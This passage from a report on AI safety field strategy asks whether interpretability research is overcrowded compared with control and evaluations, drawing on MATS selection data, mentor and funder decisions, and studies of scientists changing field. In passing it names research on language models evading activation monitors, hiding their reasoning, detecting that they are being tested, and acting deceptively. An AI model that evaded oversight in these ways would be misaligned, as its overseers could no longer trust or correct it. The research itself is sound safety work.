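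One reader of the report objected that employers' needs are a limited guide to how much good a new person would do. The reader argued that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would be solving most of the easy problems, so each additional iterator would add less than the last. But the reader said more people might still be worthwhile if transformative AI is close and the field needs usable results fast.

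One of the report's writers agreed that adding more of the same kind of person has diminishing returns, but thought 100 people were far too few for this to be a concern. Some interviewees had wanted 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The writer thought each research agenda could absorb more than 100 iterators, given enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The writer also expected five iterators, an amplifier and a connector to achieve more in interpretability than 30 iterators.

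The long lists of experiments that teams want to run are good evidence that there is more work to do, but they don't fully answer the reader's objection. A team leader who would like 50 more people knows what they would do for the team, but has much less reason to consider what they would have done elsewhere. Leaders of control teams could also ask for 50 more people. The reply is more convincing about the mix of skills, because it explains how a field could have more junior researchers than its managers can supervise and still be short of people overall.

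MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the second round, in late 2025, and found the same shortage. It concluded that the field's main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. This made employers extremely selective and kept promising people out. MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, with few interviews on governance, so the study can't show how much each area could grow.

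If supervision is the bottleneck, the most useful extra person may be someone who creates places for others. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers offer the easiest gains for people trying to build up the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) similarly argues that management and operations are neglected because they seem less exciting than working directly on the problem. Founders can have an even larger effect. Former MATS fellows lead Apollo Research, an evaluations organisation with 19 staff in McAleese's table, and Timaeus, an interpretability organisation with 8, so it is possible to create places for others in either area.

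### When AI systems run the experiments

Iterators were in high demand partly because experiments took a lot of skilled programming. In January 2026, Kidd said they were still who most organisations wanted to hire, but he expected amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two. AI coding tools were reducing the technical skill needed to contribute, and people who could not manage others or direct AI systems risked being left behind. Some companies had already changed their coding interviews to let candidates use AI.

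In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that the company's model Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all of the company's AI research, so the figure for safety research alone could be quite different.

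How AI systems affect crowding depends on how they contribute. If they make every researcher in both areas three times as productive, the comparison between interpretability and control stays the same. But if they work mostly on their own and add as much labour as 100 researchers to each area, interpretability has the equivalent of 222 people and control 111. In the logarithmic version of the model, interpretability then has to be only twice as valuable as control, instead of 11 times, for one more researcher to do as much good there. One more person also adds less in both areas, unless that person does something the AI systems can't. The more research AI systems lead, the less we can tell from a count of human researchers which area is neglected.

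Automation doesn't necessarily make it easier for newcomers to contribute. MATS concluded from its late 2025 interviews that automation was raising the standard for human researchers. An employer has less need for a beginner who can run routine experiments if an AI agent can run them overnight. This could be a particular problem for interpretability, which attracts people in large part because they can run quick, cheap experiments and show the results to a mentor.

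Checking results may become a larger part of the job. Kidd expected this to remain important, along with combining the output of several AI systems. Checking is especially important in interpretability, because a plausible explanation of a model can easily be wrong. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper he supervised on how tiny networks do a mathematical task called group composition. The evidence seemed to support his hypothesis, but a second paper showed that the explanation had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both. AI agents could produce many more explanations like the first one, and someone will have to find out which are right.

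Cheap AI labour might also make slow research more attractive. Kidd thought there was still room for people trying to understand everything inside a model, even though that might take a long time, because AI systems might later do decades of technical work in a short period. The better people understand the problem by then, the more easily they can hand it over to those systems. This is a reason for a few people to do early work in each of several areas, including ambitious interpretability, but a much weaker reason to add many people to any one of them.

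## When should personal fit outweigh crowding?

Crowding reduces the good a newcomer can do in interpretability, but some newcomers may be much better at it than at anything else. They should choose it if that advantage outweighs the effect of crowding. Few beginners have good evidence that their advantage is that large, and the little research on the subject suggests that people early in their careers can change direction with a moderate setback.

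### Whether researchers are interchangeable

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety focus too much on neglectedness and overestimate how easily researchers can move between areas. He thought he would be much less effective in another area, even leaving aside what he has learned about interpretability. He finds its problems beautiful, and quick feedback keeps him motivated. But he said anyone who has no preference between areas should probably choose a more neglected one.

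Wiblin, his interviewer, found it hard to see how someone could be an extremely good fit for interpretability but not for model organisms, scalable oversight or control. He could imagine an economist who suits microeconomics but not macroeconomics, and acknowledged that he might be too far from AI safety to see similar differences there. He also doubted that people of 19 or 20 already differ much in how well they suit such similar fields.

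Nanda admitted that he had no data from randomised trials. His impression was that the best junior researchers are far better than the decent ones, and that it is unclear how well exceptional ability transfers. Some people are driven, smart and flexible enough to succeed in most areas. Others are excellent empirical scientists, a skill that is also useful in control. Some are motivated by interpretability itself, and could probably make themselves do ordinary machine learning but would enjoy it much less.

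This only partly answers Wiblin. Flexible people and good empirical scientists could move to control without losing much. Nanda compared people who love interpretability with people doing ordinary machine learning, not with people in other areas of safety. The gap between the best researchers and the rest doesn't settle the question either, because someone who is ten times as productive as a typical researcher in both interpretability and control is no better suited to one than the other.

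Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later reported that interpretability researchers' skills and tastes "transfer well" to important, neglected problems outside the traditional field. That seems to conflict with his earlier view, though the team also chose problems to suit its comparative advantage. Moving from reverse-engineering a model to investigating its odd behaviour is a much smaller change than moving into governance.

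### How large an advantage is enough

Suppose Anna would produce 12 useful results a year in interpretability or 9 in control, and Ben would produce 8 in interpretability or 3 in control. Anna has an absolute advantage in both areas, but Ben has the comparative advantage in interpretability, where he would produce 2.7 times as many results as in control, compared with 1.3 times for Anna. If each area has one place and all results are equally valuable, Anna should work in control and Ben in interpretability, for a total of 17 results a year rather than 15.

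Now suppose there is room for everyone, but a result in interpretability is worth half as much as one in control because interpretability is crowded. Anna's 12 interpretability results are worth only 6 control results, so she should still choose control, where she would produce 9. Ben's 8 are worth 4, which is more than the 3 he would produce in control, so he should stay in interpretability.

More generally, if a result in the crowded area is worth a fraction *d* of a result elsewhere, a person should stay if

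output in the crowded area ÷ output elsewhere > 1/*d*

In this example the threshold is 2. For a real choice between interpretability and control, it ranges from about 1.2 to 11 in the earlier models of diminishing returns, if the two areas would be equally valuable at the same size. Someone who thinks interpretability is 50% more valuable than control would divide these numbers by 1.5. Between interpretability and evaluations, the threshold is at most 1.2, so a small advantage in fit is enough.

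The threshold is lower for people who already work in interpretability, because they would lose time by moving. If a researcher expects to do five more years of useful work and would spend one of them retraining for control, their output in control falls by a fifth, and a threshold of 2 becomes 1.6. A newcomer has to train for either field, so crowding should influence newcomers more.

Crowding should also influence typical researchers more than exceptional ones, which gives Nanda's argument some support. Suppose each standard deviation of ability doubles a person's output, and ability in interpretability and ability in control correlate at 0.8. Someone three standard deviations above average in interpretability would typically be 2.4 above average in control. They would produce 8 times the average output in interpretability and 5.3 times the average in control, a ratio of 1.5. For someone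 one standard deviation above average in interpretability, the ratio is only 1.15. If the correlation is 0.5, the ratios are 2.8 and 1.4. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation, and Nanda and Wiblin were in effect disagreeing about how high it is.

### What mentors look for

An unsigned analysis of MATS selection, dated May 2026, provides some evidence on whether the areas need different abilities. MATS's *Summer 2026* page supports the analysis's description of the programme, giving the same size (120 fellows and 100 mentors) and also describing several stages of admissions. The page is not evidence for the analysis's findings.

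For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model scored applicants on five attributes, and each stream's mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS estimated how each score related to an applicant's chance of being ranked by at least one stream in an area, holding the other scores constant. The table converts these estimates into the factor that multiplies the odds of being ranked when a score rises by one standard deviation.

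| Score | Interpretability | Control and oversight | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Research skill | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Interpretability mentors seem to put the most weight on mathematics and research skill, while control mentors seem to put the most on software engineering and soft skills. The analysis's written summary describes control streams as weighting mathematics strongly negatively, but the analysis's own estimate is slightly positive.

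These numbers are imprecise. The interpretability streams ranked 41 of their 604 applicants, and only 325 applicants had complete scores. The analysis also leaves out Nanda's stream. Streams that do similar research may also want different people. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking with the applicants' overall scores. Arthur Conmy ranked eight people and tended to place those with higher overall scores lower (a correlation of −0.60). For the 12 people ranked by Team Shard, a stream that covers both interpretability and control, the correlation was close to zero (−0.03).

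The totals for each area imply that at least 172 people applied to both an interpretability stream and a control stream. Comparing how the two sets of mentors judged these people would be more informative. If ability transfers well, the applicants whom interpretability mentors liked should also have done well with control mentors.

Even a clear difference in what mentors want would not prove that different people do better work in each area. MATS used a standard coding test in several cohorts, and applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because people with low scores rarely got in, which makes any relationship harder to see. Still, the result shows that we can't be very confident that selectors' preferences match later performance.

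Applications as a whole predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three earlier cohorts. Its text describes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so some of the correlation is probably due to chance.

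The ratings are also a crude measure. A single factor, labeled "overall quality" in the analysis, accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four things mentors rated. This could mean that good researchers do well on all four, or that mentors who like a fellow give them high marks on all four. Mentors also rated fellows only on work in their own stream, so nobody knows how the same fellows would have done in another area.

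MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* offers weak evidence of more specific ability. Fourteen people in Nanda's training phase failed MATS's central screening, but streams still ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's own process. He may have seen a talent for interpretability that was not reflected in their general scores. But he had already chosen to train these people, and watching anyone work for several weeks probably reveals more than an application does.

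### People who have changed area

MATS's alumni surveys provide little evidence of how often people move between research areas. In the 2024 survey, 49% of the 72 respondents were working or interning on "AI alignment/control", a category that covers several areas. The analysis of a 2025 survey groups alumni by type of employer rather than research area. Both surveys were also voluntary, and people whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to reply.

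A few individual cases are better documented, including Daniel Tan's. He took part in Nanda's training phase and spent about six months on interpretability. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Tan wrote that he thought he was reasonably competent but "just didn't get very far". He blamed a shortage of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but mainly a lack of motivation. He did not enjoy improving the field's basic methods, which seemed too far from his questions about models' goals and beliefs.

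Tan moved to a MATS stream led by Owain Evans. He admired Evans's research for using experiments that don't depend on a particular theory of models' internals to learn how models think. His case supports Nanda's view that motivation matters, because Tan had the right skills but made little progress without it. It also supports Wiblin's view, because Tan expected to do better in a closely related kind of research. But Tan had become pessimistic about interpretability as well as bored with it, so his move was not purely a matter of fit. He found the decision hard partly because others were becoming more optimistic about the field just as he was leaving.

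Others have changed direction without giving up interpretability entirely. Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's former fellows, previously maintained a widely used software library for interpretability. According to MATS, he now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, where his work also covers the risk of losing control of AI systems and how well people can monitor them. His career and Cody Rushing's move to control show that some interpretability skills are useful elsewhere. We can't tell from these examples how often such moves succeed, because people who move and then struggle are less likely to appear on a programme's website.

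### What happens when scientists change field

Research on other sciences covers far more people. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university, 38.5% of which were for a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. After accounting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, the average change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale was associated with about the same reduction.

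Students who changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than similar students who stayed in their field. But they published about as much, received about as many citations, and were as likely to be among the top performers. A referee in the new subject may have removed around three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though this result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

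Switching between areas of AI safety probably carries a smaller penalty. Interpretability and control both involve experiments on language models, so they have much more in common than physics and sociology do. A beginner who has spent a few months on interpretability also has less to lose than someone with a degree in another subject. A penalty of 5 or 10% would rarely justify staying in an area with a crowding threshold of 2. However, the students in this study chose to change subject, and people forced to change might do worse.

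Established scientists seem to lose more when they change direction. The largest study of the subject found that research has less impact the further scientists move from their previous work, a pattern called the pivot penalty. A reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction and to other explanations. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves at different times and links a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation to 25.7% more citations per paper. The reward is smaller later in a career.

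Citations are a poor guide to this choice because a crowded area has more people to cite each paper. A control researcher could do more for safety than an interpretability researcher and still get fewer citations.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others in their first 12 years, but more than others after that. One explanation it offers for the early pattern is that people switch because their area is boring or too difficult for them to make progress in. If so, poor fit causes both the low output and the switch, and those people might have done even worse had they stayed.

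Using data from the US National Institutes of Health, Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change the direction of their research even slightly. That could be because they would be less productive on a new topic, or because they like the one they have. Only the first reason supports the claim that researchers in one area can't easily replace those in another.

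### How a newcomer can test their fit

Nanda advises people who don't know where they fit to try several areas. He recommends doing lots of tiny projects, and counts dropping a bad one after two weeks as a success, because the point is to learn. In *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*, a successful applicant to his stream wished they had spent two hours on each of four projects and continued with the most promising. Someone choosing between areas could similarly try one small project in each of interpretability, control, evaluations and technical governance.

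A trial is worth the time if it might change the person's decision. Suppose a newcomer would do 10 units of good a year in control. In interpretability, after allowing for crowding, they have a 20% chance of doing 15 units and an 80% chance of doing 5, an average of 7. Without more information, they should choose control. If a month-long trial reliably showed how much good they would do in interpretability, they could expect 11 units a year, because they would switch only if they would do 15 there. The trial loses about 0.8 units of work, which the extra unit a year would make up in ten months. A real trial is less reliable, but even one that identified only half of the people who would do 15 units, and wrongly encouraged nobody, would make up the lost work in 20 months.

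A fair comparison needs similar conditions in each area. Someone who follows a polished interpretability tutorial and then struggles alone with a vague idea for a control project will learn more about the teaching materials than about their own abilities. A better test is to replicate a small published result in each area, spend the same amount of time on both, and ask someone who works in that area to comment. Tan's experience suggests that people should also notice whether they want to continue once the novelty has gone, which may take months.

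Applying to several areas takes little time at first. MATS estimates that its general application takes one or two hours, although some mentors then set further tests. Many people who get a place also don't join their first-choice stream. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, only 40 of the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026 did, and 24 joined a stream they had placed fourth or lower. Rejection by a particular stream is weak evidence of a poor fit, because mentors ranked fewer than 3% of the 9,143 applications that MATS counted.

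## How have training programmes and mentors responded?

MATS cut the share of its fellows working on interpretability from 44% in winter 2023–24 to 23% a year later, mainly by accepting fewer interpretability mentors. The share has shown no clear trend since. The work has also changed, at least in Neel Nanda's stream, where fellows now start from a practical safety problem and use whatever method suits it.

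### The winter 2023–24 cohort

According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and staff replies to readers, 44% of the research by that winter's 63 MATS fellows was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control. Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the closing symposium and filled the first day. The interpretability figures include more than mechanistic interpretability, which featured in only 37% of the talks.

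Nanda alone had ten fellows. If all of them worked on interpretability, they made up more than a third of the cohort's interpretability researchers.

MATS said it was moving away from interpretability because mechanistic interpretability was over-represented in the cohort. It didn't say that the research had failed. MATS thinks the value of one more mentor depends on who the other mentors are, so it wants a varied set of research directions that can still succeed overall if some fail. It was also wary that, with about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, it could unintentionally steer the whole field by backing too many mentors with the same style of research. Like the critics, MATS was arguing about marginal value, but it didn't say what share interpretability should have.

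For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. In the retrospective, MATS had also promised a larger share for evaluations, but it planned to give them 17%, one percentage point less than before.

A reader noticed that the summer programme still had many interpretability mentors. One of the mentors replied that the count was 11 out of 39 (28%), compared with about 8 out of 23 (35%) in the winter. This count excluded three people whom MATS had listed under interpretability but whose work the mentor did not consider mechanistic interpretability in a narrow sense. Including them raises the summer figure to 36%, so whether the share fell depends on how those three are classified.

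Nanda objected that the number of fellows matters much more than the number of mentors, because some mentors take many more fellows than others. He is right on the question of talent, since a mentor with ten fellows trains as many people as five mentors with two each.

It is unclear whether MATS met its target, because it doesn't seem to have published the split of fellows by area for summer 2024. It reports about 90 fellows and 40 mentors for that cohort, including at least four governance mentors. In the next cohort, interpretability's share was well below 35%.

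### How MATS chose its mentors

By winter 2024–25, MATS had the advisory board it had planned to help it select mentors. That season, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to have places for 80 fellows.

MATS had twelve advisors rate the applicants out of ten, mostly in fields the advisors knew. Six worked on some kind of interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), with some overlap. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average rating of at least 7. It then chose some of those rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors were biased.

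| Area | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (how AI agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

More people applied to MATS to mentor in interpretability than in any other area, but MATS accepted the smallest share of them. At the average acceptance rate of 44%, it would have had about 11 interpretability mentors instead of 7. Those 7 took an average of 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.9 in the other areas, so interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the fellows.

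The low acceptance rate could mean that advisors gave interpretability applicants lower ratings, or that MATS passed over those with middling ratings in favour of people in other fields. Low ratings wouldn't necessarily reflect a poor opinion of the field, because the advisors were judging individuals as well as research directions. An area that attracts many newcomers probably also has many people who have only recently become able to supervise others.

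Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, including Nanda and Lee Sharkey, so the group doesn't seem hostile to it. One reader complained that a count of advisors by field gave outsiders little reason to trust the process. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors but didn't publish their ratings.

The board has since grown. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS surveyed 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, and that their ratings influenced the balance between areas most. MATS adjusts the result to keep some variety.

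### Cohorts in 2025 and 2026

Later cohorts are harder to compare because MATS has published different kinds of information about them. For summer 2025, the simplest rule is to count a project as interpretability if MATS put it in that track. By that rule, 11 of the 71 research posters listed by MATS (2025) were on interpretability (15%), and 16 of the 88 fellows named on the posters worked on those 11 (18%). Half of the 16 were in Nanda's stream.

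Counting posters by method would give a somewhat higher share. At least four posters in other tracks rely on a model's weights or activations, including one on whether language models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Adding these four brings the share to 21%. But some of the 11 may not qualify under this rule. One is about using language models to look for biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and there is no mention in its summary of reading anything inside those models.

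For the programme running in January 2026, Kidd put interpretability at 26%, evaluations at 27%, and oversight and control at 18%. These are probably shares of mentors, since his interviewer had asked about mentors.

The best available breakdown of streams by subject for summer 2026 comes from MATS's own analysis of selection. It lists 8 of the 34 empirical streams it covers under interpretability, including one that it also lists under control. Adding Nanda's stream, which the analysis leaves out, gives 9 of 35, or 26%. Interpretability's share of the whole cohort was probably lower, because this count excludes streams on subjects such as policy.

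| Cohort | Basis of the figure | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned share of fellows' research | 35% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by their mentor's track | 23% |
| Summer 2025 | Fellows named on posters, by track | 18% |
| January 2026 | Probably mentors, by track | 26% |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams, by subject | 26% |

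The fall from 44% to 23% is too large to be explained by a few doubtful labels, but the later differences could be. The rise from 18% to 26% could also come entirely from counting mentors and streams instead of fellows.

When MATS cut interpretability's share of its fellows, the number of interpretability fellows also fell, from about 28 in winter 2023–24 to 18 a year later. But MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026. If a quarter of them worked on interpretability, that would be 30 people, slightly more than before the cut despite the smaller share.

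### Interpretability inside a broader track

Interpretability was one of six MATS tracks in summer 2025. It is now part of a large empirical track that also covers control, scalable oversight, evaluations, red-teaming and robustness. Kidd explained that MATS had divided its old tracks by theories of how research would reduce risk, and wanted to divide the new ones by the type of work and the type of person who does it. MATS tells applicants that the empirical track is for people whose main tool is machine learning engineering.

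This lets newcomers delay choosing a research area. Someone who likes experiments can apply to the empirical track and then to streams in both interpretability and control. They still have to choose streams in the second stage, before working with any of the mentors.

### What the courses teach

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed his 2023 essay around the start of 2025 and was glad that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their teaching. The winter 2024–25 figures for MATS support his view of that programme.

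ARENA has broadened its course since 2023, but most of the evidence for this comes from after Segerie's review. It shows that he was right about the direction of change, but it doesn't show how far ARENA had moved by the time of his review. For ML4Good, the evidence is mainly Segerie's own account, and he had inside knowledge of the course but was not an independent judge of it.

MATS has also tried to teach fellows about areas outside their own. In winter 2023–24 it held seven weekly discussions on strategy, including one on how to prioritise AI safety research and one on which governance measures would reduce risk. The median fellow went to four, and about half of fellows would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in. The discussions could have influenced what fellows did next, but they came too late to change that cohort's mix of research areas because every fellow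 already had a mentor.

### What Nanda asks of trainees

Nanda influences many more newcomers than he accepts as fellows. For winter 2023–24 he admitted 30 people to a training phase lasting about a month, and another 14 audited it but could not become fellows. They read papers on reverse-engineering small models and on sparse autoencoders, watched Nanda do research, and worked on problems in pairs. They also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. Ten of the 30 became fellows after a two-week research sprint.

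This training takes a lot of newcomers' time, but it also lets them test their fit. Jay Bailey, who took part a year earlier and didn't get a place, said it helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue interpretability long term.

In 2024, much of the research in Nanda's stream went into improving the field's own tools. MATS's page on that summer's cohort lists a paper by Nanda and two fellows on a better way to train sparse autoencoders, and another by Nanda, two fellows and Sam Marks on measuring their quality.

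By summer 2025 his fellows were working on more practical questions. Two of them studied which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most to its answer, partly without looking inside the model. Two investigated emergent misalignment, and two altered models' activations so that the models would behave during a test as they would in normal use. The remaining two used sparse autoencoders, but to analyse large collections of text.

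Trainees' projects shifted before Nanda's team at Google DeepMind publicly described its move to pragmatic interpretability in late 2025, so the announcement didn't cause the shift. More likely, both came from the same change of mind, and fellows' results may have contributed to it.

Nanda made the new approach explicit in the description of his summer 2026 stream. He asks fellows to work out what stands between the current situation and where people would want to be by the time of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then to choose a part of the problem they can study in today's models. They might look for signs of deception, explain why a model did something worrying, or stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. Simple methods are welcome, such as reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes, so a fellow could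 spend the summer in this interpretability stream without examining a model's activations.

Arthur Conmy's stream has a similar emphasis. His fellows test interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare them with baseline methods, and he prefers applicants who want to make interpretability useful.

For newcomers who like interpretability but worry that it is crowded, streams like these are a reasonable compromise. Their projects overlap with evaluations and control, so some of the benefit goes to those areas. The streams also answer critics who think too many people attempt full reverse-engineering. None of the 11 interpretability posters from summer 2025 describes trying to reverse-engineer a whole model, although MATS's description of the track (*Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*) still included the question of whether researchers could do this from a network's weights.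 The streams do much less for critics who, like Segerie, would rather see people move into governance.

Nanda advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area, but by 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows. His advice and his mentoring are compatible if his stream mostly takes people who are unusually well suited to interpretability, or if they move on afterwards. Some do move on. Adam Karvonen, who worked on measuring sparse autoencoders as a fellow in 2024, returned in 2025 to train models to introspect, under Owain Evans in the evaluations track. Jacob Drori, who had reverse-engineered tiny networks in another 2024 project, came back to study how training can make a model's written reasoning hide what the model is doing, in the oversight and control track. But some of the people Nanda turns away after his sprint stay in interpretability, because Conmy interviews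 people from that group.

### How others received the change of direction

Not all mentors have followed Nanda. Some MATS fellows still work on more theoretical approaches, for example at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit seeking a systematic way to explain how networks produce their behaviour. Kidd still sees room for ambitious work, and described the research at Timaeus and Simplex, which both supply MATS mentors, as "maybe more moonshotty, but very promising".

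Outside MATS, an OpenAI researcher soon defended ambitious interpretability, but Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards practical work, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did. Trainees who want jobs at either company therefore have a career reason to choose practical projects, whatever they think of ambitious work.

### Priorities, mentors or demand

Applicant demand had little to do with the fall in interpretability's share at MATS. MATS chooses mentors first and gives each a number of places, so an area doesn't get more fellows when more people apply to it. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% in winter 2023–24. Interpretability was also still the most common interest among applicants when its share fell.

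More people applied to mentor in interpretability than in any other area, so a shortage of interpretability mentors can't explain the fall either. But a shortage of governance mentors did limit what MATS could offer in place of interpretability. A commenter who worked in AI policy argued in the discussion of the retrospective that fellows' interests depended on how MATS selected people, and so were not a fixed constraint. The commenter cited the ERA fellowship, which planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance.

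Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit more governance mentors. It approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes it approached 25, and seven said they were interested. He thought other programmes were already using much of the available talent, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's Berkeley community.

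By winter 2024–25, governance applicants could have filled more places than they got, so a lack of applicants was no longer the main limit. In January 2026, Kidd said governance's share had barely changed in two years. MATS's selection committee had rated governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its own members worked in governance. Kidd thought good governance research was harder to do, partly because it is harder to tell which actions would help.

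The evidence therefore suggests that MATS deliberately chose to reduce interpretability's share. It said in advance that it would do so, then accepted interpretability mentors at half the rate of those in evaluations or control. Its stated reasons suggest that its view of what another interpretability mentor would add had changed more than its view of the field. Some of the pressure may have come from funders, since MATS had acknowledged after its summer 2023 programme that its choice of mentors depended partly on their preferences.

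Keeping interpretability's share down may take continued effort, because some fellows later become mentors, as Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus did. The large interpretability cohort of 2023–24 could lead to many applications from would-be interpretability mentors a few years later, even if newcomers are less enthusiastic about the field by then.

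## How have funders and AI companies responded?

Funders have kept paying for interpretability research, but several now ask for practical uses and comparisons with simpler methods. No major funder seems to have said that the field as a whole is crowded. Investors and AI companies have created more interpretability jobs, and Anthropic's CEO has called for many more people to join the field. Published grant data is too incomplete to show whether funding has raised or lowered interpretability's share of researchers.

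### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of mostly public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders it lists.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, eight of which involve a model's internals. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 as favourites and set a high bar for three others.

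| Area involving internals | Priority | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Uses of a model's internals for realistic tasks |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to find by sampling |
| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | Tests of how well probes catch bad behaviour |
| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Alternatives to sparse autoencoders |
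| Toy models | Ordinary | Small networks that help explain large ones |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Standard tests for comparing techniques |
| Externalising reasoning | Ordinary | Small models that do more of their reasoning in text |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | New designs that are easier to understand |

Only five of these eight clearly count as interpretability. The estimation work is meant to provide assurance without anyone understanding the model in detail, and work in the last two areas changes how developers build models. Those five are 24% of the 21 areas, close to interpretability's 20% share of researchers in McAleese's headcount. But the areas may not have received equal funding, and Open Philanthropy warned that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew well.

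The funder was keener on research that didn't involve models' internals. It marked six of those 13 areas as favourites, including control evaluations and jailbreaks, compared with two of the eight that did involve internals. It also encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to choose one of its favourites, which gave someone deciding between finding features and testing control methods a reason to choose control.

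Open Philanthropy came closest to calling an area crowded in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a longer guide for applicants. For work on finding features, it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape", and it preferred new approaches over small changes to sparse autoencoders. It thought transparent architectures had long had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", though it admitted that it might not be able to recognise good proposals on the subject. Critics say much the same about interpretability in general, but Open Philanthropy said it only about this small part of the field.

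Anyone proposing a practical application had to compare it with the best methods that don't use a model's internals. The guide cites a study in which adjusting sparse autoencoder features was no better than rewording the prompt at reducing a model's bias. Open Philanthropy also knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight. Open Philanthropy wrote this before the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and months before Nanda's team announced its move to pragmatic interpretability.

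The guide allowed ambitious work on a small scale. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to reverse-engineer a wider range of toy networks, because it worried that too much of the field's knowledge came from Nanda's modular addition model and closely related ones. The request probably moved more people between kinds of interpretability than out of the field.

### Who chooses the grants

In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025), who works on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, reported that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. Mendel did not break the totals down by area.

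Individual grants went both to interpretability and to other areas. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page lists a $743,500 grant in April 2025 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts at Stanford. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of the funder's money, Redwood Research received $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on projects related to the 2025 request. Redwood is best known for AI control, but the grant description doesn't specify the projects' subjects.

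Interpretability's funding also depends on whom the funder employs. Commenting on Mendel's post, a colleague wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, which the colleague knew less well. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other, similarly important areas because it had no specialists in them. If so, a popular field may attract money partly because it produces more people who can judge proposals.

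The same colleague thought that many of the researchers Mendel funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, so these grants may have taken few people from other areas. But the post was an advertisement to recruit grantmakers, and the colleague had no figures for how many researchers this applied to.

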